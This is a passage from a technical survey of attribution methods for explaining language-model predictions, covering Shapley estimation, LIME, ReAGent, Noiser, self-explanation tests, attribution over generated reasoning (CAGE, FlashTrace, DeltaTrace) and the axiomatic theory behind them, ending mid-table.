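Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent words, which means 2ⁿ versions of a text with n words. That is about a million versions for 20 words and about 10³⁰ for 100 words. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) calls the exact calculation infeasible for models with many features.

A shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. Each order yields one estimate for every word and needs only n − 1 new queries, since every order begins with the baseline and ends with the full text. A single estimate can be far off. In the toy model, one order gives "not" either −1 or 3, while the correct value is 1. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

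KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the same values from a regression. It fits a linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the text, with one coefficient per word, and gives a copy that keeps k of the n words the weight

π(k) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. For a text of ten words, a copy that keeps one word or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the linear model to match the original exactly on the baseline and the full text.

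In the toy model, only the two one-word texts have finite weights, and these are equal. KernelSHAP therefore minimises (−1 − φ₁)² + (−2 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The solution is φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 0, as before.

For longer texts, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the copies. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the regression with averaging over orders on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three out of 100. The regression was much more accurate on both, while averaging was effective mainly for small or nearly linear models. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert, 2020) found that the original version has negligible bias and much lower variance than an unbiased alternative. It also introduced ways to detect when the estimates have converged and to measure their uncertainty, so a developer can tell whether a difference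 between two words' scores is only sampling noise.

### LIME

LIME also fits a linear model to the outputs on altered copies, but it gives more weight to copies closer to the original text. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned that even a very complex model may behave almost linearly near one input. The fitted model is a local surrogate, and its coefficients are the words' scores. They showed only a fixed number of words to keep the explanation readable.

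Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard procedure for a text with d distinct words:

1. Pick a random number from 1 to d and delete that many distinct words, chosen at random, wherever they occur.
2. Record the model's probability for the label on the shortened text.
3. Repeat this to get 5,000 copies.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, and fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which words are present.

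The weight depends only on t, the share of distinct words deleted, and on the kernel width ν:

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν² )

At the default width of 0.25, a copy missing a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing nine tenths has 0.02. The average copy is missing about half its words, so the neighbourhood is much wider than the word "local" suggests. At a width of 0.1, a copy missing half its words has a weight of only 0.01.

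For the toy model, a linear fit to all four versions of the text with equal weights gives coefficients of 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", the same as the Shapley values. As the weight of the empty text shrinks towards 0, the coefficients approach 3 and 2, the leave-one-out scores. So a setting that most users never change can affect whether "bad" appears irrelevant or appears to be strong evidence for a positive label.

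This also happens with real text. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" against the kernel width, keeping the classifier and document fixed. The coefficient was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. The effect of the width depends on the data. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tried five widths from 0.15 to 0.35. LIME's scores on the paper's measure of faithfulness ranged from 67 to 79 on IMDB reviews, but only from 78 to 81 on HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech.

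The random deletions are another source of variation. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. For posts in another classification task, the selected words could change from run to run. Using more copies makes the scores steadier. In Mardaoui and Garreau's proof, the number of copies that guarantees stable scores grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and it also rises steeply as the kernel narrows. This worst-case number is far more than anyone uses, but it means that a more local explanation is also noisier for the same number of queries.

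Zhang and colleagues also tested the size of the neighbourhood on artificial data whose rule changed from region to region. With the default sampling, LIME mostly found the features that divided the data into regions, and missed those that decided the label within some of them. For a point in one such region, LIME recovered the three features that mattered there when the samples were drawn ten times closer. The data was numerical, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to text, but the result illustrates that with a wide neighbourhood, LIME can return features that separate regions of the data when the developer wants those that decided a particular prediction.

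Zhang and colleagues also fault an explanation for selecting words irrelevant to the topic. Such words are weaker evidence against the explanation, because the classifier may really use them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and LIME attributed one of its predictions to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. These words correctly indicated a problem with the classifier, even though it got 94% of its test posts right.

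LIME passes some basic checks. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that it gives large coefficients to the decisive words when the model is a simple decision tree. For a linear model, LIME's score for a word is approximately the model's coefficient for that word times the word's value in the input, which is also the score from input times gradient.

### Methods built for language models

A developer may need a separate attribution for every token that a generative model produces. Zhao and Shan (2024) designed *ReAGent* for this setting. It replaces tokens instead of deleting them, which keeps the altered text closer to ordinary language. The replacements come from RoBERTa, an encoder model trained to fill in missing words.

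ReAGent starts with random scores. At each step it replaces a random 30% of the tokens and measures Δp, the fall in the probability of the target token (the one it is explaining). It then adds log((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)) to the score of every replaced token and subtracts the same amount from all the others. If the probability falls by 0.4, for example, the replaced tokens gain 0.85 and the rest lose 0.85. Over many steps, the tokens whose replacement tends to lower the target's probability get the highest scores. The process stops when the target token is still among the model's three most likely predictions after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Because ReAGent replaces many tokens at once, it sometimes replaces two redundant words together, which leave-one-out never does. A final softmax makes all the scores positive, so a word that makes the target less likely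 looks much like an irrelevant one.

Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Their faithfulness test randomly zeroes parts of each token's embedding according to the token's score. They describe ReAGent as consistently more faithful than seven other methods, but it came first in more than half of the individual comparisons, not all. It did best on prompts with one decisive clue, such as "Tennessee" before the prediction "Nashville".

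The advantage of using RoBERTa seems to be speed. With its suggestions, ReAGent stopped after an average of 108 to 364 steps, depending on the model, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 for random replacement words. But the random words scored higher on Zhao and Shan's measures of faithfulness, with higher comprehensiveness on all six models and higher sufficiency on four.

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the embeddings instead of changing the words. The noise is meant to be small enough that the altered input stays close to what the model was trained on. For each token, the method draws a random noise vector and searches for the largest multiple of it that can be added to the token's embedding without changing the model's top prediction. It then takes the smallest of these multiples across all tokens, adds that much noise to each token in turn, and scores the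 token by the resulting fall in probability. It uses ten noise vectors to reduce the effect of chance. Because it alters only one token at a time, it should have the same difficulty with redundant words as leave-one-out.

Across six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, Noiser had the highest average faithfulness on all three datasets, and leave-one-out came second on two. The faithfulness test, which Zhao and Shan also used, corrupts embeddings, as Noiser does. This may have helped Noiser against methods that remove whole words. On both Gemma models, scaling the noise by its expected length did better than Noiser's rule for setting the amount of noise, so that rule is less clearly the best than Ghasemi Madani and colleagues claim.

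In a second test, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, received the top-scoring half of the words in a prompt and had to guess the missing last word. Leave-one-out, the simplest method, did best. The model guessed correctly for 51% of prompts with the words from leave-one-out and 45% with those from Noiser. This test measures whether the words would let another model reach the answer, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

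### Access and cost

The table gives the computation needed to explain one prediction about a 100-word text, treating each word as one token. The figures for Noiser and ReAGent follow from the steps described above.

| Method | Access needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | probability of the output | 101 |
| Shapley value, exact | probability of the output | about 10³⁰ |
| Shapley value, 100 random orders | probability of the output | about 9,900 |
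| KernelSHAP | probability of the output | chosen by the user |
| LIME | probability of the output | 5,000 by default |
| ReAGent | probability of the output, top three tokens, and a copy of RoBERTa | about 650 to 2,200, for prompts of 35 to 50 tokens |
| Noiser | the model's embeddings | about 11,000 |

All of these methods except Noiser need only an API that returns probabilities. The estimate for ReAGent assumes two queries per step and the three runs that Zhao and Shan average. Scoring larger features takes fewer queries, which is how ContextCite and MExGen make removal practical for long contexts.

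Some services return only text, without probabilities, so leave-one-out can detect a word's influence only if removing the word changes the answer. A developer can estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question repeatedly, but 100 repetitions still leave a standard error of up to 0.05, and they increase the number of queries for a 100-word input from 101 to 10,100.

### Asking the model for its important words

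Another approach is to prompt the model to list the words that were important to its prediction. This takes far less computation, since it needs only one extra query and no probabilities. The answer usually doesn't rank the words, so it amounts to a score of 1 for each listed word and 0 for the rest. The model generates this list the way it generates any other text, so the list may have no connection to the calculation behind the original prediction.

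Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, devised a test of such lists. They asked a model to classify a text, then to list the words without which it could not do so. They masked the listed words and asked for the classification again in a new session, so the earlier conversation could not influence the answer. The model could also answer "unknown". If it could no longer classify the text, they counted the list as faithful.

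Madsen and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using only texts that the model had classified correctly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave mostly faithful lists on bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories with questions, and on RTE, where the model judges whether one passage implies another. It did poorly on IMDB reviews and on MCTest, a set of questions about longer stories. Mistral, with only 7 billion parameters, was by far the best on the reviews. Rewording the request made little difference for the large Llama 2, the only model they tried it on. They concluded that users should not generally trust these explanations. All the models date from 2023, so the results don't give a failure rate for current ones.

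Part of the difference between tasks may come from the test. A question in bAbI depends on about two words, a person and a place, so masking a short list of words can remove everything the model needs. A film review may show the reviewer's opinion in a dozen places, and a list that misses a few of them fails the test even if the model relied on every listed word. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that listed every word would pass. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for a variant in which the model masks the words itself, but did not see it happen. A model might also answer "unknown" simply because the text contains many masks. Masking the same number of random words would help rule this out, since the model should still be able to classify that text.

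## Explaining text that the model generates

Every token that a language model generates becomes part of the input for the next one. When a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir.", its input for predicting "noir" contains both the English sentence and "Le chien est". An attribution for "noir" can therefore credit words that the model produced itself. The probability of a response y_1, …, y_T to a prompt x is a product with one factor per token:

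p(y_1, …, y_T | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

### Five choices behind every score

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst has made five choices, which together form what he calls an Attribution Contract:

- The score is the number to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability.
- The parts held fixed stay in the input unchanged while the method varies the rest.
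- The output is the text to explain, either one token or a longer span.
- The generative process is how the model produces text. Most models work from left to right, but a diffusion model gradually refines the whole text.
- The eligible features are the parts that can receive attribution.

There are at least three ways to set up the attribution for the translation. In each, the model generates the output from left to right, and the score is the output's log-probability.

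| Question | Output | Held fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "noir" next? | "noir" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which part of the prompt explains "noir"? | "noir" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
| Which part of the prompt explains the translation? | the French sentence | the French sentence | the prompt |

With integrated gradients, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est" under the first contract and to "black" under the second. Nguyen holds the French words fixed by using a baseline in which they already have their real embeddings. The French words therefore score exactly 0, although the model still uses them to make its prediction.

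Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B with 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, and answers of at most 16 tokens. With nothing held fixed, the tokens that the model had already generated received 29% of the attribution (ignoring signs), the question received 25%, and the system prompt received 10%. The other 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens, much of it to the token that marks the start of the text, which carries no content.

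When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens by attribution changed too. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and they shared just over half of their top five tokens. Some of this reordering may be numerical error, because switching between experts makes integrated gradients unreliable on this model. Repeating the attribution for one contract with different numbers of integration steps would help separate numerical error from the effect of holding the generated tokens fixed.

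Nguyen uses "self-attribution fallacy" to mean reading a score from the first contract as if it came from the second. Suppose a model summarises a report and includes a date that isn't in it. A developer explains the date with nothing held fixed and finds that the preceding words of the summary get most of the credit. These scores show only which of the available tokens helped predict the date. They don't show that the report played no part in the error, so they don't justify changing how the model samples its words. To find a misleading passage in the report, the developer has to hold those preceding words fixed and score only the report.

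That second contract also misses some of the input's influence. Suppose a passage in the report led the model to write "on the anniversary of", and that phrase led to the false date. The passage will get little credit for the date, because it influenced the date through words that the analyst holds fixed. This gap is small in a 16-token answer, but it becomes the main problem when a model reasons at length.

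### Why this token and not another

Changing only the score can also change the ranking of the prompt tokens. On the same questions, the rankings for the logit and the log-probability of the same token correlated at only 0.57. They differ because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a word that raises every logit in the vocabulary by 2 gets credit when the score is the logit but not when it is the log-probability, which stays the same.

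The rankings for the probability and the log-probability correlated even less, at 0.47, partly because of how integrated gradients works. A plain gradient would rank the tokens identically for both scores, because at any single input the gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p. Integrated gradients averages over a path along which p changes, and using the probability as the score gives more weight to the points where p is high.

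Yin and Neubig (2022) changed the score to explain why a model produced token a rather than an alternative b. According to Nguyen, such contrastive attributions are different from, and more interpretable than, attributions for a alone. When the score is the difference between the two logits, the choice between logits and log-probabilities no longer matters, because the softmax denominator cancels:

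z_a − z_b = log p(a) − log p(b)

Subtraction also cancels the contributions of words that support both tokens equally. Suppose "Le chien est" adds 3 to the logit of "noir" and "black" adds 2. For "blanc" ("white"), "Le chien est" also adds 3, since any colour could follow it, and "black" subtracts 1. The contrastive scores are then 0 for "Le chien est" and 3 for "black". If the alternative is the feminine form "noire", much of the credit should move to "chien", because the noun's gender determines which form is correct. Contrastive attribution therefore doesn't always credit the prompt. It also requires an alternative, which is much harder to name for a paragraph than for a single token.

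### Tracing an answer to its sources

People who use a model to answer questions from documents often want to know which passages led to the whole answer. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each source as a feature and the probability of the complete response as the score. It removes random sets of sources and measures the probability of the original response each time. It then fits a sparse linear surrogate, in which most coefficients are zero, and uses the coefficients as the attributions, as LIME does.

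If either of two passages would be enough for the answer, leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, because removing one still leaves the other. Removing several sources at once avoids this problem. An ordinary linear fit to all four combinations of the two passages gives each a score of ½. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, the successor to ContextCite. As the title indicates, AT2 learns to produce attributions from the model's attention, so it needs access to the model's internals.

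Some services return neither probabilities nor internals. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, a framework that can work from text alone. MExGen drops part of the context and has the model write a new answer. A function called a "scalarizer" then measures how similar the new answer is to the original. One scalarizer compares the embeddings of the two answers, and another estimates whether the original answer implies the new one. When the service does return probabilities, MExGen can instead use the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens.

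Regenerating the answer after removing part of the context changes what the attribution explains. In one of Monteiro Paes and colleagues' examples, the context states that Beyoncé was born and raised in Houston, and the question is where she was born. If everything about Houston is removed, the model replies that the information is missing, and the similarity to the original answer drops to 0.01. If only "and raised" is removed, the model still correctly replies that she was born in Houston, but the similarity falls from 1.0 to 0.4. The words "and raised" get credit for changing the wording of the answer, which may not be what the user wanted to know.

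MExGen reduces the number of queries by scoring paragraphs or sentences first, then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words and scoring those. For a document of 40 sentences with 25 words each, leave-one-out on every word takes 1,001 queries, while scoring the sentences and then the words of the three highest-scoring ones takes about 116. With leave-one-out scoring, though, two sentences that repeat the same fact may both score 0 in the first round, so MExGen never splits them.

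The framework can also use C-LIME, a version of LIME that makes five or ten queries per unit, rather than the thousands LIME makes regardless of the input's length. C-LIME drops only a few units at a time, so its altered copies stay much closer to the original than LIME's. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested these methods on summarization and question answering. They report that MExGen's explanations can be more faithful than those from the available alternatives, including asking DeepSeek-V3 to rank the parts of its own context. Some of the text-only scalarizers produced explanations close to those from log-probabilities, which is encouraging for anyone limited to a closed model.

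Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, explain an answer without querying the model that wrote it. Beforehand, they collect prompts and the target model's responses, and train a second network to give each pair an energy, which is low when the prompt and response belong together. The training contrasts real pairs with false ones. Some false pairs combine the prompt with a response from a human or another model, which teaches the network the target model's style. Others combine parts of a prompt with parts of a response to a different prompt, which teaches it which prompt and response sentences belong together.

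A smaller network, the interpreter, then learns to select prompt sentences for any chosen part of the response by minimising

E(selected sentences, target) − E(remaining sentences, target) + λ × (amount selected)

The selected sentences should fit the target well, the remaining ones should fit it badly, and the last term discourages the network from selecting everything. After training, each explanation takes one pass through the interpreter.

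Rezaee and colleagues tried this on three instruction-tuned models that they treated as closed, using conversational answers and factual biographies, and describe the quality of the attributions as competitive. They also state that the method is observational and doesn't model causes, which is a serious limit. Suppose a prompt mentions that Paris is the capital of France and then asks for the capital. The sentence fits the answer "Paris", so the interpreter would probably select it, even if the model would have given the same answer without it. ContextCite would detect this because, unlike the interpreter, it removes text and measures the effect on the target model each time it is used.

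### When reasoning absorbs the credit

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For example, given the prompt "Anna has 3 boxes. Each box holds 4 pens. How many pens does she have?", a model might write "3 × 4 = 12" and then answer "12". If an analyst explains only the answer and removes "3" from the prompt, the probability of "12" hardly changes because the model can still read the calculation. The prompt therefore seems irrelevant, even though the answer depends on it through the calculation.

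*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with AttnLRP on Qwen-3 8B. The model had to find several facts scattered through a long text, either answering directly or reasoning first. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. With generated tokens left out of the ranking, the top 10% of tokens included 26% of the relevant input tokens when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it reasoned first.

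In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace influence through the generated text. Their framework, CAGE, applies any ordinary attribution method to each generated sentence in turn, using the prompt and all earlier sentences as features. It sets negative scores to 0 and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence sum to 1. This produces a graph with weighted links to each generated sentence from the text before it.

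Suppose the answer "12" gets 0.9 of its influence from the calculation and 0.1 from the question. The calculation gets 0.45 from each of the two facts in the prompt and 0.1 from the question. CAGE multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths:

| Prompt sentence | Direct | Through the calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna has 3 boxes." | 0 | 0.9 × 0.45 | 0.405 |
| "Each box holds 4 pens." | 0 | 0.9 × 0.45 | 0.405 |
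| "How many pens does she have?" | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.19 |

Walker and Ewetz use the term "row attribution" for the earlier approach, which discards the scores of generated text and keeps only the direct column. It would give all the credit in this example to the question. For a longer response with weights in a matrix A, direct influence is A, influence through one intermediate sentence is A², and so on. The total is

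A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

so a single calculation covers every path.

Because CAGE rescales the scores, those of the prompt sentences always add up to 1, even when the model would have given the same answer without them. The scores therefore show each sentence's share of the influence, but not how much influence the sentences had in total. CAGE also sets negative scores to 0, which removes any evidence against the answer. Walker and Ewetz added this rule because negative values made the totals unstable as they passed through the graph. In their tests, relaxing either rule substantially reduced faithfulness.

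They compared CAGE with row attribution on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, a task of listing some of the facts in the prompt, and MoreHopQA, whose questions take several steps to answer. They used five underlying methods, including integrated gradients, ReAGent and removing one sentence at a time.

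On the arithmetic problems, a relevant sentence counted as covered if its share of the attribution was within 50% of an equal share. With three relevant sentences, that means between 1/6 and 1/2, so CAGE covers all three in the pens example and row attribution covers none. CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. On Llama 3 8B, it raised coverage from 0.26 to 0.44 for the removal of single sentences, but lowered it slightly for integrated gradients, from 0.160 to 0.151. The measure favours evenly spread scores, so it would give low coverage to a correct attribution when one sentence matters far more than the rest.

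In the second test, Walker and Ewetz masked the prompt sentences in order, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons that they present in detail, by an average of 11% on MoreHopQA and the fact lists and 16% on arithmetic. This is strong evidence that following the generated text improves on row attribution. They left out surrogate methods, so the comparison doesn't establish that CAGE is better than ContextCite, AT2 or MExGen.

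### Attributing thousands of tokens at once

CAGE needs a separate attribution for every generated sentence, and a version that worked on tokens would need one for every token. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats a whole span of tokens as a single target. It builds on Information Flow Routes (IFR), an earlier method that splits the vector at each position into the contributions of other tokens. If y is the vector and z is one contribution, the importance of z is

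max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values. For y = (3, 1) and z = (2, 0), this gives 4 − 2 = 2. For z = (−1, 0), which works against y, it gives 0, so FlashTrace can't identify evidence against an output either.

In an attention head, the contribution of source token j to target token i is an attention weight α_ij times a vector v_j that doesn't depend on the target. The total contribution to a span is therefore

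Σ_i α_ij v_j = v_j × Σ_i α_ij

FlashTrace adds up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and does the slow vector computation only once per source. For a span of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, while IFR, the fastest alternative, took over 38 minutes.

This shortcut loses some information because it also adds the target vectors together. If two of them were (3, 0) and (−3, 0), they would cancel and no source would get any credit. To measure this loss, Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace on MoreHopQA with a version that traces every token separately. They used RISE, a deletion test in which a faster fall in the output's probability gives a lower, better score. FlashTrace scored 0.128 in 0.72 seconds, and the full version scored 0.116 in 11.2 seconds. FlashTrace's score is about 10% worse, which is probably acceptable for most uses, though Pan and colleagues describe the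 two as matching.

To trace the reasoning's credit back to the prompt, FlashTrace runs again with the reasoning tokens as the target, each weighted by the credit it received in the first pass. Suppose the first pass gives 0.1 to the prompt and 0.9 to the reasoning, and the second gives 0.6 to the prompt and 0.4 to the reasoning. The prompt then has 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the reasoning keeps 0.36. Further passes would move more of that 0.36 to the prompt. Pan and colleagues used only one extra pass in their main experiments because they found this was usually enough.

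FlashTrace's largest gains were on variable tracking, a synthetic task in which the model follows a chain of assignments through a long text. It recovered 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens on Qwen-3 8B, while no other method exceeded 26%. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, its RISE score was only slightly better than IFR's (0.348 versus 0.354, where lower is better).

### Rivals that explained something else

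Nguyen's rule for testing an attribution is to change only the eligible features and measure the same score that the attribution explains. Several comparisons with FlashTrace don't meet this standard. On 133 programming exercises, FlashTrace got a RISE score of 0.013 and IFR got about 0.71, but Pan and colleagues explain that the IFR baselines attributed only the final line of code, while FlashTrace attributed all of it. A method that explains one line should not be expected to find what the rest of the program depends on, so most of this gap may not come from how the two methods compute their scores.

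The large lead on variable tracking also depends on the set-up. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, reran the methods on the examples that Pan and colleagues had released, with the same model. They attributed only the answer tokens and ranked only tokens in the body of the passage. These are the percentages of relevant tokens in the top 10% for the two versions of the task on which both groups used that cut-off:

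| Method | 2 steps, Pan and colleagues | 2 steps, Liang and colleagues | 4 steps, Pan and colleagues | 4 steps, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 14 | 81 | 25 | 70 |
| AttnLRP | 21 | 83 | 23 | 71 |
| FlashTrace | 70 | 72 | 76 | 68 |

Both older methods overtook FlashTrace on the shorter chains, where its results hardly changed even though Liang and colleagues gave it three extra passes instead of one. The older methods also beat it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They evidently contained the information needed to find the relevant tokens. Their poor results in the first comparison came largely from what they had to explain and which tokens could be ranked, two of the choices in Nguyen's contract.

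Liang and colleagues' own method, DeltaTrace, also avoids tracing credit through the reasoning. It uses the log-probability of the entire response, including the reasoning, as the score. In the pens example, masking "3" in the prompt makes the model less likely to write "3 × 4", so "3" gets credit. But a prompt word also gets credit for contributing to a digression in the reasoning that had no effect on the answer.

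DeltaTrace runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which end-of-text tokens replace the words to be explained. It then works backwards through the model's operations like a gradient method, but uses each operation's actual change between the two runs instead of its slope at one point. When two factors of a product both change, it splits their joint effect equally between them, so its scores for the toy model of "not bad" match those of integrated gradients. The scores are signed and sum to the measured change in log-probability.

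On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks. On MATH it scored 0.232, against 0.349 for FlashTrace (lower is better). The deletion test masks words with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline, which gives DeltaTrace an advantage over methods with a different baseline or none. Recall of relevant tokens doesn't depend on that token in the same way, and DeltaTrace had the highest recall on all four versions of variable tracking, averaging 88% against 79% for IFR.

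Conversations between a user and a model that calls tools have the same problem on a larger scale, because each reply draws on earlier replies. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a reply back one turn at a time. On TauBench, a set of such conversations, this raised the share of correct source turns found from 18% to 87% on average with AT2 or averaged attention as the scorer. It also raised the share from 40% to 77% for a scorer based on semantic retrieval, which uses nothing from inside the model. Much of the gain therefore comes from the structure of the conversation, and finding the right source turn is weak evidence that a method has identified what the model relied on.

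## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

Since the formula of the "not bad" model leaves the division of its score open, theorists have tried to narrow the options with axioms. Let φ_i(F) be the score of feature i when the target score is F. Most of this work uses some version of four axioms:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Σ_i φ_i(F) = F(x) − F(x′) | The scores sum to the change from the baseline. |
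| Zero for unused features | φ_i(F) = 0 if F never depends on x_i | A word that the model ignores gets no credit. |
| Symmetry | φ_i(F) = φ_j(F) if swapping i and j never changes F | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. |
| Linearity | φ_i(cF + dG) = cφ_i(F) + dφ_i(G) | Scores add up when target scores do. |

The Shapley value with a fixed baseline satisfies all four axioms, and so do integrated gradients if the function is smooth enough. Leave-one-out and input times gradient satisfy every axiom except completeness, which rules out their scores of 3 for "not" and 2 for "bad". Linearity lets a developer get a contrastive attribution by subtracting the scores for one token's logit from the scores for another's. Taking norms breaks linearity. If a token's gradients for two target scores are (3, −4) and (−3, 4), the gradient of the summed score has norm zero, but the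 two separate norms add up to 10.

LRP's scores depend on how a network is written, which violates another axiom, implementation invariance. This axiom requires equal scores for any two networks that compute the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows how a method can lose this property. For the product x₁x₂x₃, with every feature 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, symmetry requires each feature to get a third. Deep SHAP, a variant that applies the Shapley value layer by layer, gives x₃ a half and the others a quarter each if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first. AttnLRP's rule of splitting the relevance in half at each product gives the same scores.

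### Why the axioms lead to the Shapley value

For words that are either present or absent, only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this by splitting the function into blocks, each of which is nonzero only when every word in some set is present. The toy formula −a − 2b + 4ab already has this form, so the proof takes four steps:

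1. The block −a ignores "bad", so "bad" gets 0 and completeness gives "not" −1.
2. By the same reasoning, "bad" gets the whole −2 of the block −2b.
3. Swapping the words doesn't change 4ab, so symmetry and completeness give each word 2.
4. Linearity adds the blocks, which makes 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

The axioms leave no choice at any step. Giving the whole 4 to "not", because it reverses "bad", requires rejecting symmetry. That is defensible, since symmetry depends only on the function and not on the words' different roles in the sentence.

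Without symmetry, the other three axioms allow more than one attribution. For example, crediting words in reading order satisfies all three and gives "not" −1 and "bad" 2. Lundberg and Lee had claimed that their own three properties guaranteed uniqueness without symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi refuted this with the product of three features, where crediting the features in a fixed order has all three properties but gives all the credit to the last feature. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness with a symmetry condition added.

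The four axioms no longer single out one method when features vary continuously, as embeddings do. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of 0 for both features and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give the whole score of 1 to x₁, because raising x₂ alone would change nothing at any point along the straight path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

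Further axioms can settle the choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley value, but the answer depends on which axiom is added. Proportionality requires that if the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, integrated gradients satisfy this with scores of 180 and 36, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Another axiom requires that if a function never decreases in a feature, that feature's score never falls when its value rises. Using this axiom in place of proportionality leads back to the Shapley value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each uniqueness result for integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

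### What it means to remove a word

The axioms don't settle how to remove a word, and the choice can change which words get credit. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" and 0 otherwise. One training review in ten contains "superb", and "masterclass" appears in some of those reviews but in no others. These are the Shapley values for a review that contains both words:

| How the software fills the gaps | "superb" | "masterclass" |
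|---|---|---|
| leaves them empty | 1 | 0 |
| draws each missing word independently | 0.9 | 0 |
| uses training reviews that contain the remaining words | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the last row, every training review with "masterclass" also contains "superb", so the average output is 1 whichever of the two words remains. The formula therefore treats them as interchangeable, although the classifier never uses "masterclass". The axioms still hold for the averages that go into the formula, but not for the model.

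Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes. The model used three of ten measurements, but the version based on matching training examples gave nonzero scores to the other seven. The version with a fixed baseline gave those seven a score of 0. An auditor who relied on the matching version could wrongly conclude that a model had used a forbidden feature.

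However, matching avoids the unnatural inputs that an empty gap or an independent draw can create. The same trade-off applies to methods for text. When ReAGent uses RoBERTa to replace "superb", the most likely replacement in that context may be "superb" itself, and the prediction then hardly changes even if the model depended on that word.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Completeness ties the scores to a baseline that may be far from the input, while many practical questions concern small changes to the input. Consider three functions of a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

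| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| 3x up to ½, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | falls |
| 2x up to ½, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |

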